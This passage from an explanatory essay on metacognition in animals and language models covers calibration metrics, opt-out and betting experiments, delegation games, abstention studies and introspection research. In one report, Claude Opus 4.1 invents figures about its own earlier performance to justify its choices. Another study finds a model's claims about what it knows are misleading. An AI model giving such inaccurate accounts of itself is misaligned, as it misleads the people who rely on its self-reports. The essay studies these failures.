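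| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The 0.928 for arithmetic is less impressive than it looks because the problems ranged from 4 + 9 to 622 × 363 − 596, so anyone could guess which were harder. Kadavath and colleagues shared this concern and compared two models trained on different text. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on trivia questions that only it got right (46% and 48%) than on those that only the other got right (41% for both). This difference is a small sign of self-knowledge.

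P(True) raises a different doubt, because a high score may reflect skill at checking answers, whoever wrote them. Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) is a judgment about the world, of whether a proposed answer is correct, and that the model has no explicit way of knowing whether it wrote that answer. Smaller models' answers were also easier to judge than larger models' answers, whatever the size of the model judging them.

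The results support the claim that confidence levels are easier to fix than confidence rankings. Without examples from the task at hand, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was badly calibrated, and nearly every arithmetic answer got a P(True) above 50%. Adding examples mostly improved the calibration and left the separation about the same. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback also looked very poorly calibrated, but one adjustment to its probabilities largely fixed this on three tests.

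More recent models still sort their answers imperfectly. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC2 of 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, almost the same as C's, though GPT-3.5 was overconfident as well. Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that sensitivity is generally weak to moderate. Before attempting a task, leading models can predict whether they will succeed with better than chance accuracy, but their predictions don't improve as they become familiar with the task. Long chains of reasoning can raise accuracy while making the model worse at judging its answers afterwards. A few studies found that commercial models sorted their answers better than people sorted theirs, for instance when predicting American football results, but these studies tended to use fewer than 50 examples.

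### A learner that is never wrong

C still makes six errors among its confident answers. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a framework called KWIK that forbids such errors. The learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know".

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. An adversary chooses the true one and then poses questions in any order. The learner either gives an answer within a tolerance ε of the truth, or says "I don't know" and then observes the answer, perhaps with some noise. A single answer outside the tolerance fails the run. To succeed, the learner must keep the chance of a failed run at or below δ, and must never say "I don't know" more than a fixed number of times, which depends on ε, δ and the hypotheses. Without that limit, it could succeed by never answering.

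When there are finitely many hypotheses and no noise, a simple method works. Suppose a diner knows that exactly one of eight ingredients makes her ill, and wants to predict the effect of each meal. She keeps a list of suspect ingredients. If a meal contains none of them, she predicts that she will be fine, and if it contains all of them, she predicts that she will be ill. Otherwise she says "I don't know" and eats the meal. If she falls ill, she crosses off the suspects that weren't in the meal, and if she doesn't, she crosses off the ones that were.

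Each admission removes at least one suspect and never the culprit, so she can make at most 7. The adversary can force all 7 by serving the harmless suspects one at a time. If each meal contained half the remaining suspects, she would need only 3. With |*H*| hypotheses, the maximum number of admissions is |*H*| − 1.

A learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" far more often than a learner that guesses would make mistakes. If every meal contained one ingredient, the diner could predict each time that she would be fine. She would make at most one mistake, after which she would know which ingredient was responsible. Li and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the learner must discover which of *n* yes-or-no conditions have to hold together for something to happen. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need to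 say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(*n*/2) times. For 40 conditions, that is 41 mistakes compared with about a million "I don't know" answers.

The diner's guarantee assumes that the truth is among her hypotheses, that there are finitely many of them, and that every observation is correct. Li and colleagues relax the last two assumptions, giving methods for certain infinite sets of hypotheses, such as straight-line relationships, and for noisy observations. With noise, the learner has to say "I don't know" more often. By their formula, learning how often a biased coin lands heads, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% certainty, takes about 740 such admissions. They left open what to do when the truth may not be among the hypotheses.

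Large neural networks are a poor fit for these assumptions. If each of a billion parameters is a 16-bit number, there are up to 2^(16 billion) possible networks, so a limit of |*H*| − 1 admissions is too large to be useful. Nobody could list all the networks that fit the data. Even with such a list, the method would hardly ever answer a new question, because a set of networks flexible enough to fit almost any data will nearly always include some that fit everything so far but disagree about the next case. Ordinary training selects a single network and doesn't check whether the alternatives agree with it. The training text also contains errors, and there is no guarantee that any of the possible networks is right about everything. The KWIK guarantee therefore doesn't apply when a chatbot says "I don't know".

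### What a perfect ranking leaves out

B ranks its answers perfectly but would fail as a KWIK learner at its first wrong answer, because it never outputs "I don't know". Its confidence ratings can also mislead a user who asks only one question. If B gives its answer 95% confidence, she will probably act on it, and it will be wrong. To interpret the 95% correctly, she would have to know that B gives its right answers 99%. AUROC2 depends only on comparisons between answers, so it can't show whether any one rating is a sensible guide to action.

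Inconsistent confidence levels can even make the ranking worse. Suppose B gave 99% to right answers and 95% to wrong ones in history, but 94% and 90% in physics. It would still rank right answers above wrong ones within each subject, but its wrong history answers would outrank its right physics answers. With 35 right and 15 wrong answers in each subject, AUROC2 for the whole set would be 0.75.

A defender of this view can reply that turning a feeling of doubt into a percentage is a separate skill from knowing oneself. Fleming and Lau treat the feeling and its conversion into a number as distinct processes, and note that researchers have paid little attention to how people learn the conversion. The reply is fair when someone has a record from which to correct the percentages, but those corrections don't always carry over to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, the P(IK) estimates in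 Kadavath and colleagues' study were far too low on the missing-word task. Their Brier score was 0.431 (lower is better), while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

The second view treats metacognition as the ability to rank one's right answers above one's wrong ones, which is the part of self-assessment that is hardest to supply from outside. But a system could rank its answers perfectly and still give no usable warning before a mistake, so anyone who thinks metacognition has to guide individual decisions will want more than a ranking.

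### Testing the ability to sort

To test a system's metacognition under this view, a researcher needs questions that the system sometimes gets wrong and a confidence scale with many levels. The ratings don't have to be probabilities, so a scale from 0 to 100 will do. She should decide beforehand whether to test predictions or judgments of finished answers. If she wants both, she should collect them in separate sessions, since predicting failure might change how the system approaches the question.

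She should keep subject and difficulty as constant as she can, or compute AUROC2 separately for each group of similar questions. If C had given every capitals question the same confidence and every chemistry question the same lower confidence, its AUROC2 would be 0.5 within each subject, and the 0.786 would come entirely from the difference between subjects.

The test shouldn't be short. *Building metamemorial knowledge over time*, an eye-tracking study of how people judge their own memory, notes that critics have long found gamma unstable from one half of a test to the other. Short tests may be part of the reason. When Rahnev compared odd and even trials for 17 measures, including gamma and AUROC2, the average correlation was 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for comparing individuals. For a system like C, chance can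 move AUROC2 by about 0.09 either way with 100 answers and by about 0.04 with 400.

Alongside AUROC2, a researcher should report the error rate at a few levels of coverage chosen in advance. If the system can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, AUROC2 should stay above 0.5 within groups of similar questions, and the error rate should fall as the system drops its lowest-confidence answers.

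## Third view: metacognition is acting on one's own uncertainty

On the third view, metacognition is using one's own uncertainty to make better decisions, for example by passing on a question, asking for help or checking an answer first. The system doesn't also have to say how sure it is. Being able to tell right answers from wrong ones is only useful if it changes what one does. A quiz contestant who doubts some of her answers but gives them anyway loses as many points as someone who gives the same answers without any doubts.

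One argument for this view is that reports are easy to imitate. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, points out that language models are trained on so much human writing that they can produce convincing introspective talk without introspecting. A model may write "I'm not certain about this" only because people tend to write that in reply to similar questions. Gaining points by passing is harder to fake, because the system has to pass on the questions it would get wrong. The test also works without language, so researchers can give it to monkeys as well as language models.

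### When passing pays

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and passing scores 0. Let *p* be the chance of being right. As with zxsimon's bet, answering is better than passing only if its expected score, *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2, is above zero, so *p* must exceed two thirds. More generally, if a right answer gains *g*, a wrong one loses *l* and passing gains *s*, answering is better when *p* > (*l* + *s*)/(*g* + *l*). In animal experiments, a wrong answer often earns nothing and passing earns a small treat. If the treat is worth 60% of the reward for a right answer, the animal should take the test only when its chance of success is above 60%.

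With the payoff of +1, −2 and 0, the three imaginary systems would score as follows:

| System | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| B, taking its numbers at face value | 100 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| B, passing whenever it says 95% | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 54 | 6 | 42 |

If C had passed on forty questions at random, it would have averaged 42 right answers, 18 wrong ones and a score of 6. The other 36 points in its score come from choosing well which questions to pass on. B's score again depends on whether it acts on the difference between 99% and 95%, and we can't tell that from its ratings alone.

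A is right to answer everything, since 70% is above the two-thirds threshold. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, the threshold would be 75%, and A should pass on everything. It would then score 20 points higher than if it answered everything, even though it can't tell any of its right answers from its wrong ones. So a system can benefit from a general doubt about its own ability as well as from doubts about particular answers. A test with a single payoff would not detect the general kind in A.

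### Animals that decline a test

In the 1990s the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues began giving animals a way to skip difficult trials. In one experiment a dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip to an easier trial, and the dolphin used this mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes. Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* describes a later memory test by Smith's team, in which two rhesus monkeys saw a series of images, then a single image, and answered "there", "not there" or "don't know". People tend to save "don't know" for images from the middle of the series, which are the hardest to remember, and the monkeys did much the same.

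But an animal could learn to skip hard trials without monitoring its own uncertainty. Suppose the dolphin was right half the time with tones just below 2,100 hertz. After hundreds of trials, it could have learned that pressing the third paddle after these tones earned it more fish.

One response is to withhold feedback, so that the animal can't learn which hard trials it fails. In 2010 Justin Couchman and colleagues, including Smith, found that monkeys still avoided the hardest trials without trial-by-trial feedback. Le Pelley's reply, *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* (2012), showed that a simple reinforcement learning model, which repeats whatever has led to reward, could reproduce the main results. The monkeys' rewards were delayed, but an animal can still learn from delayed rewards.

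Peter Carruthers has a different objection, which would apply even to an animal with no relevant reward history. Beliefs and desires come in degrees. An animal that only weakly believes a tone is low has only a weak urge to press the "low" paddle, so its desire for a safe option may be stronger. Its uncertainty affects its choice, but the animal need not think about that uncertainty.

Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment is the best-known answer to the cue-learning objection. A monkey studied a picture on a touchscreen, waited, and then chose whether to take a test before seeing it. The test was to find the studied picture among four. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining the test earned a food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than peanuts. On a third of trials, they had to take the test. According to the review *Towards a comparative science of emotion*,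 the monkeys were right more often when they had chosen the test than when they had no choice.

Since the monkeys decided whether to take the test before the four pictures appeared, they couldn't have based that decision on the pictures. Hampton also varied the wait. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox that reviews the earlier research, reports that the monkeys remembered less after long waits and declined more tests, but stayed accurate on the tests they chose to take. A learned habit of declining after long waits can't explain why they did better on chosen tests than on forced ones after the same wait. The monkeys also declined more often on the occasional trials when Hampton left out the picture to be studied.

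Further evidence comes from bets placed after an answer. The Arctic fox study describes an experiment in which Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace showed monkeys six pictures, then nine, one of which came from the first set. After picking one of the nine, the monkey chose between a risky bet, which gave a large reward only if the pick was right, and a safe bet, which gave a small reward either way. Monkeys made the risky bet more often after right picks. They had first learned to bet on judgments about what they could see, and they kept betting this way when the task tested memory. This transfer is hard to explain by cues learned in the first task. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* extends the declining method to memories of which event came first.

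*Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a recent review, notes that most experiments offer the option to decline at the same moment as the test. An animal might then decline because no answer attracts it much. Hampton's design makes that unlikely, so memory itself is the most plausible guide to the monkeys' choices. Carruthers could still say that a weak memory directly causes a monkey to decline, without any thought about the memory. A defender of the third view can accept this, because the view requires only that the animal's own uncertainty guide its choice.

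### Ackerman's Delegate Game

Ackerman adapted the opt-out test for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate. Beforehand, it sees a record of an earlier round of 50 questions, showing its own answers and whether the teammate got each question right. The aim is to maximise the team's correct answers, so the model should delegate when it is less likely than the teammate to be right.

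The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Ackerman used each in multiple-choice and short-answer form, making four question sets. Each model had answered all the questions in an earlier session without a teammate. If it could detect its own uncertainty, it should later delegate the questions it had got wrong more often than those it had got right.

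A model could also delegate questions that merely look difficult, so Ackerman controlled for surface cues, including subject, type of answer, length, the share of characters that weren't letters, and human ratings of difficulty where available. Where the model's probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get each question right. The resulting partial correlation measures whether the model still delegated more of the questions it had got wrong, after controlling for these cues. It is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one.

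Many models had values reliably above zero, and newer models tended to do better, but the highest value across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3. Few models showed the effect on all four sets.

This measure can underrate a model that makes good use of a poor signal. If the model's uncertainty barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, decisions based on it can't do much better. Ackerman therefore also compared decisions with the entropy of the model's earlier answer, which measures how widely the model had spread its probability over the options. For four options, entropy is 0 bits when one option has all the probability, 1.36 bits when the split is 70-10-10-10, and 2 bits when all four are equal. With surface cues again controlled for, the partial correlation between decisions and entropy reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. This is decent evidence that some models act on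 something related to their own uncertainty.

The models don't act on their own uncertainty consistently. Their estimates of how hard a question would be for people, together with the other surface cues, often predicted delegation at least as well as their uncertainty did. Some cues were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

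Some models also hardly delegated, even to a teammate who had got everything right. The four OpenAI models were significantly biased toward answering in fifteen of sixteen comparisons. This bias makes a low score ambiguous, since a model that can identify its weaknesses but tends to answer anyway will score much like one that can't identify them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what either it or its teammate would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

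In an ordinary multiple-choice game, delegating is one option alongside the answers, so a model might delegate only because it doesn't strongly favour any answer. Ackerman therefore had some of the more successful models decide whether to delegate before answering. The effect shrank but generally remained. In another variant there was no teammate, and models could pass instead, with 1 point for a right answer and minus 1 for a wrong one. Their decisions then followed the estimated difficulty for people more closely, so a model can do well even on a behavioural test by acting like a typical person.

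Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. In most cases, their ratings were more strongly related to surface cues, and less strongly to entropy, than their choices in the game were. This supports the main argument for the third view. The explanations that Claude Opus 4.1 volunteered for its choices were even less reliable. It had no feedback on its earlier answers, yet it claimed in one explanation to have got 11 of 50 right and in another 32, apparently to fit the decision it was about to make.

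### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would answer. The model sees a question from the earlier session but not its previous answer. It is told that the answer was wrong (which may be untrue) and has to choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman needed a neutral baseline. In this version the model learned only that its response had been "lost in transmission" and that it should choose again. If a model changed 30% of its answers in the neutral version and 51% in the game, its score would be

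(0.51 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.3,

or 30% of the possible improvement. Many of the models improved on their baselines, but the best got only about halfway to a perfect score.

A model could also change more answers by choosing at random, by picking implausible options or by becoming more erratic. Random choice would give only chance accuracy on the questions the model had previously got wrong, but the successful models beat chance. A preference for implausible options wouldn't favour the model's original second choice, yet most models favoured it. Erratic choice should raise the entropy of the new answers, and it rose in several models. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did well enough on all three checks, on both multiple-choice sets, to rule out these explanations.

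The models changed their answers most readily when they had been unsure. This is odd, because someone who can foresee her own answer should find it easiest to avoid when she is sure what it would be. Ackerman concludes that the models may anticipate their answers differently from people. The game doesn't really test acting on uncertainty, since a model could predict exactly what it would answer without being able to judge whether that answer is right.

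### Making one error costly

If a system acts on its uncertainty, its decisions should also change with the stakes. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested this in an experiment separate from their work on confidence ratings. They told a model that one of two responses was risky and measured how its decision criterion shifted.

A doctor reading scans has such a criterion. Each scan gives her some amount of evidence for a tumour, and she reports one when the evidence exceeds a certain level. The standard formula for that level is

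*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)],

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. If she reports tumours in 84% of the scans that have one and 16% of those that don't, *c* is 0. Suppose she then learns that a false alarm would be disastrous, and raises *c* to 1. Her hit rate drops to 50% and her false-alarm rate to about 2%. If she had just withdrawn reports at random until her hit rate was 50%, she would still raise false alarms in about 10% of healthy patients. Raising the criterion works better because it withdraws the reports with the weakest evidence.

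Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks: deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". They used at least 10,000 sentences for each estimate. GPT-5 always shifted away from the risky response. On speech and writing, its criterion was −1.21 when one response was risky, −0.13 with no stated risk, and 1.00 when the other was risky. DeepSeek's values were −0.43, 0.05 and 0.23. DeepSeek and Mistral usually shifted away from the risky response too, but often by much less than GPT-5, and in a few cases they didn't clearly shift.

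On the positive-or-negative task, GPT-5's criterion moved from −0.63 to 0.93 without a clear change in its ability to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Switching answers at random would have reduced that ability, so GPT-5 was probably switching where its evidence was weak. But a spam filter with an adjustable threshold also switches its answers where the evidence is weak. The models had no option to pass, and weighing evidence about a sentence isn't the same as doubting one's own judgment of it.

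In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let models abstain and told them how confident they had to be to answer. As the required confidence rose, GPT-4o abstained more, especially on questions where it had put less probability on its chosen answer in an earlier session. But it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained about half the time even though the instructions required only 46% confidence. Gemma 3 27B had the opposite problem and almost never abstained until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers then tried twenty rewordings of the instructions and used the one that worked best, so a model's failure to abstain may partly reflect how it interprets the instructions.

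### Does confidence cause abstention?

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it if both depended on how hard a question looked. Kumaran and colleagues first checked this by comparing how strongly confidence and other factors predicted abstention. When GPT-4o could abstain freely, its earlier confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant outside information, or the question's wording and topic. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

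They then changed Gemma 3's activations, the long lists of numbers with which a language model represents the text it is reading. They averaged the activations over 25 questions on which the model was confident, and subtracted the average over 25 on which it wasn't. Adding this difference to the activations during new questions should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less confident. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

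The effect is large, but part of it is built into the method. The researchers chose the confident questions by subtracting the probability of the abstain option from the probability of the best answer. The difference they added probably included a tendency to avoid the abstain option, which would reduce abstention even if the model's confidence in its answer did not change. They estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence, but this estimate has the same weakness because it also counts the abstain option's probability as part of confidence.

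A later experiment avoids much of this problem. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence with no mention of abstaining. The models then decided whether to show the answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4, Kumaran took the difference between activations for answers rated with high and low confidence, and removed the part related to the probabilities the model gave its answers. Using the rest to push the model toward low confidence still made it abstain more. Pushing it toward high confidence had less effect, perhaps because it already rarely abstained. This is better causal evidence, although it comes from one model and 200 test questions.

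The same study suggests that a model can act on its confidence without acting wisely. Across eight models, stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. A model that abstains whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would show some difference even if its confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. So, in four models that answered without a long chain of reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of the confidence ratings that answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

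A contestant who passes on every question about dates because dates make her nervous is acting on her uncertainty. But if she is as good at dates as at everything else, this helps her no more than passing at random would. Her passing shouldn't count as metacognition, so the third view needs the condition that acting on uncertainty improves the results.

### When reports and knowledge part

A model can also deny knowing something that it then gets right. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether financial researchers can rely on a model to say which past events it knows about, since a model that remembers what the market did can seem to predict it. The paper's benchmark, FinDendro, is built from 2,226 dated facts about American inflation, interest rates, share prices and similar matters.

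In one version of each question, the model picked a value. In another, each value appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the 1,340 facts that remained after controls for easy guessing, where chance would give about 27%. It claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226 facts. The published figures imply that it claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340 controlled facts, which is still far below 76%.

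GPT-5's claims about what it knew were informative, since it was right about 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it didn't. Perhaps it says "I know" only when nearly certain, which would be reasonable. But its "I don't know" is a poor guide to whether it should answer. Among the facts it said it didn't know, it was right about 75% of those from before its knowledge cutoff in late 2024 and 33% of later ones. With a payoff of +1 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, answering would gain an average of 0.25 points per question in the first group and lose about 1 point in the second. A user who saw only "I don't know" couldn't tell which group the fact belonged to.

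Two small Qwen models erred in the opposite direction, claiming to know about 70% of the facts but getting fewer than 40% right. Claims also changed with the framing of the question. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the previous month, the share of predictions for which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Some of the drop in claims came from GPT-5 simply following the instruction to pretend.

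FinDendro shows that a model's reports about what it knows can be misleading. It doesn't show that the model's actions would be a better guide, because GPT-5's claims to know carried no reward or penalty. Testing that would require adding a payoff and checking whether GPT-5 passed on the 33% group while answering the 75% group.

### Testing for action

A researcher testing this view should first have the system answer every question with no option to pass. In a separate session, she should announce the payoff and let the system choose whether to answer or pass before it sees any answer options, but make it answer anyway on a random third of the trials. She should give no feedback during the test and use a kind of task on which the system hasn't practised passing. With language models, she should also try several wordings of the instructions.

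The main result is the difference in accuracy between chosen and forced answers, within groups of questions that look equally difficult. C would get 90% of its chosen answers right and 70% of its forced ones, while A would get 70% of both. If C chose by subject alone, the difference would disappear within each subject. With 100 chosen and 100 forced answers, chance can move C's 20-point difference by about 11 points either way. For a difference as small as GPT-4o's, she would need about 700 of each to reduce that margin to 5 points. She should also report how many more points each model scores than it would by passing equally often at random.

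Finally, she should vary the penalty for a wrong answer. If the system never passes, even when a mistake loses 100 points, it may be ignoring the payoff, and the test is weak evidence about its metacognition. C should answer its sixty confident questions when a mistake loses 2 points and none when it loses 20, because the threshold for answering at the 20-point penalty is about 95%. If it answers the same sixty at every penalty, it may only have a habit of passing on the other forty.

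## Fourth view: metacognition is access to one's own internal states

A system could do well on every test so far using only information that an outsider has. Suppose C lowers its confidence whenever it sees a chemistry question, because its training text mentioned that language models are bad at chemistry. Its confidence could still be calibrated, its right answers would tend to get higher ratings than its wrong ones, and it would gain points by passing on questions. But it would judge any other language model in the same way. Similarly, a doctor who spots early arthritis on an unlabelled X-ray that happens to be her own learns something about herself by a method that works just as well on other people.

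On the fourth view, metacognition requires access to one's own internal states. One reason for requiring this is practical. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) point out that if a third party could produce a model's self-report by the same method, the report is no more useful than an outside evaluation. Internal information would help most when appearances mislead, for instance when a question looks easy but this particular system doesn't know the answer well.

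Researchers usually call this access introspection, but they disagree about how much it requires. The most lenient definition requires only that an internal state cause an accurate report of itself. A stricter one also requires the report to be more reliable than an outsider's, and the strictest requires the system to represent its own state as well.

### A report caused by what it describes

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose the lenient definition, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. They apply the definition to two kinds of report from Google's Gemini models.

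In one example, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan don't count this as introspection, because the model was most likely imitating the way human writers describe their work.

The other report was about sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The model gives each candidate word a probability, and a temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the only candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 94% and 6%, and 1.5 changes them to 72% and 28%. Higher temperatures therefore make the text more erratic. Users can set a different temperature for each conversation, so a model can't learn its current value from training.

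When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini directly to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one. They had more success when they asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and concluded that its temperature was low because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and concluded that its temperature was high.

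Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection. The temperature affected the sentence, the model reasoned about the sentence, and that reasoning led to the report. They were illustrating a concept rather than measuring accuracy, and they note that Gemini sometimes judged wrongly.

### The thermometer objection

Song and colleagues reply with a thought experiment. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she reads it and reports a fever, her report is accurate and the state of her body caused it, but she hasn't introspected. Gemini likewise judged its temperature from a sentence that anyone could have read.

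They therefore require privileged access. A system introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, a third party could record everything that happens inside a model, and hardly anything would count as privileged.

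To test models' reports about temperature, Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or just a sentence, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence.

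A second experiment compared the writer's own judgment with those of other models that saw the instruction and the sentence. The writer was no more accurate than the other models, and none of them did better than guessing.

These results count against introspection on the lenient definition too, since a report that depends on the word "crazy" instead of the temperature is neither reliable nor caused by the state it describes. If a model correctly inferred its temperature from its own text, but other models could do so equally well, Comșa and Shanahan would call that introspection and Song and colleagues wouldn't.

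In principle, a model could have an advantage here. It could check the probability it had given each word in its sentence, and infer a high temperature if many of the words were improbable. Another model would have to rely on its own, somewhat different probabilities. But the models in the experiment showed no sign of making this check.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of privileged access. It tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour.

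In one question, the researchers asked the model to predict the second letter of its response if it were asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would have said "Togo", the right prediction is "o". In other questions, they asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to predict immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the original question in a separate session and checked the prediction against its answer.

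Before training, the models did about as well as a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets, and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained models on the same number of examples of another model's behaviour.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
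|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data probably wouldn't have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%. However, GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

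The models also learned to predict the probabilities of their own behaviours, although their training examples gave only the most likely behaviour. For example, a model that names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10% should predict "a" as the second letter of its answer with 70% probability. On a task of this kind, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7. Training one model to predict another reduced it only to 21.3. The effect was weaker for Llama on other kinds of question.

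In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On new questions where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

The ability was narrow. Models were poor at predicting features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They couldn't detect when an opinion in the question would bias their answers. The training also didn't consistently improve their scores on other tests of self-knowledge, including one in which copies of a model had to coordinate.

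Models may have some of this ability without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four tasks, including predicting a particular word of their own replies. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). This is modest evidence, particularly since nearly every model scored above 90% on one of the tasks.

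However, a model may have an advantage in predicting itself without introspecting. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), an earlier paper by three of Song's team, warns that the advantage could come from differences between the two models, such as different training data. Someone who assumes that everybody shares her tastes will predict herself better than she predicts strangers, even if she has never examined her tastes. Similarly, Llama's habits may be easier for Llama to learn because they are already its own. A fairer test would compare Llama with a model as similar to it as possible.

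### Simulating an answer and monitoring it

Binder and colleagues suspect that their models simulate themselves. When a model is asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally compute "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why long responses are hard to predict, since the model cannot compose a whole story before answering. It would also explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed its new behaviour, because the simulation would use the same altered network.

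In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that simulation gives a model privileged access, because an outsider can't recover the model's answer from the question alone. But an outsider who can run the model can ask it to complete the phrase and read the second letter herself, using about as much computation. The access is then no longer privileged on a strict reading of Song and colleagues' definition, although they cite the result as evidence of privileged access.

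Singh and colleagues also require a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state, such as "I guessed this answer". Simulation doesn't need one, because someone asked for the fourth letter in her spelling of "rhythm" can spell the word in her head and give the letter without thinking about her own spelling. The simulation doesn't tell her whether her spelling is right, so a model could predict its answers perfectly and still be unable to recognise its mistakes.

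In an online discussion of the work, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers agreed that a model's behaviour and its predictions may come from similar processes. They said they were claiming only that the models introspected according to the paper's definition, not that the models did anything very self-aware. They also said the result wasn't obvious, because it is easy to design experiments in which models show no advantage in predicting themselves.

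In one task, Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. But in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the text, which accounted for about a quarter of the shift they examined. The request may therefore have made the model process the dilemma more thoroughly without giving it any access to its own internal states.

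Singh and colleagues stress that a second-order representation must do more than vary with another state. A language model uses its activations when it judges whether a film review is positive, as it does for everything, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. In their analogy, an ordinary computer program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

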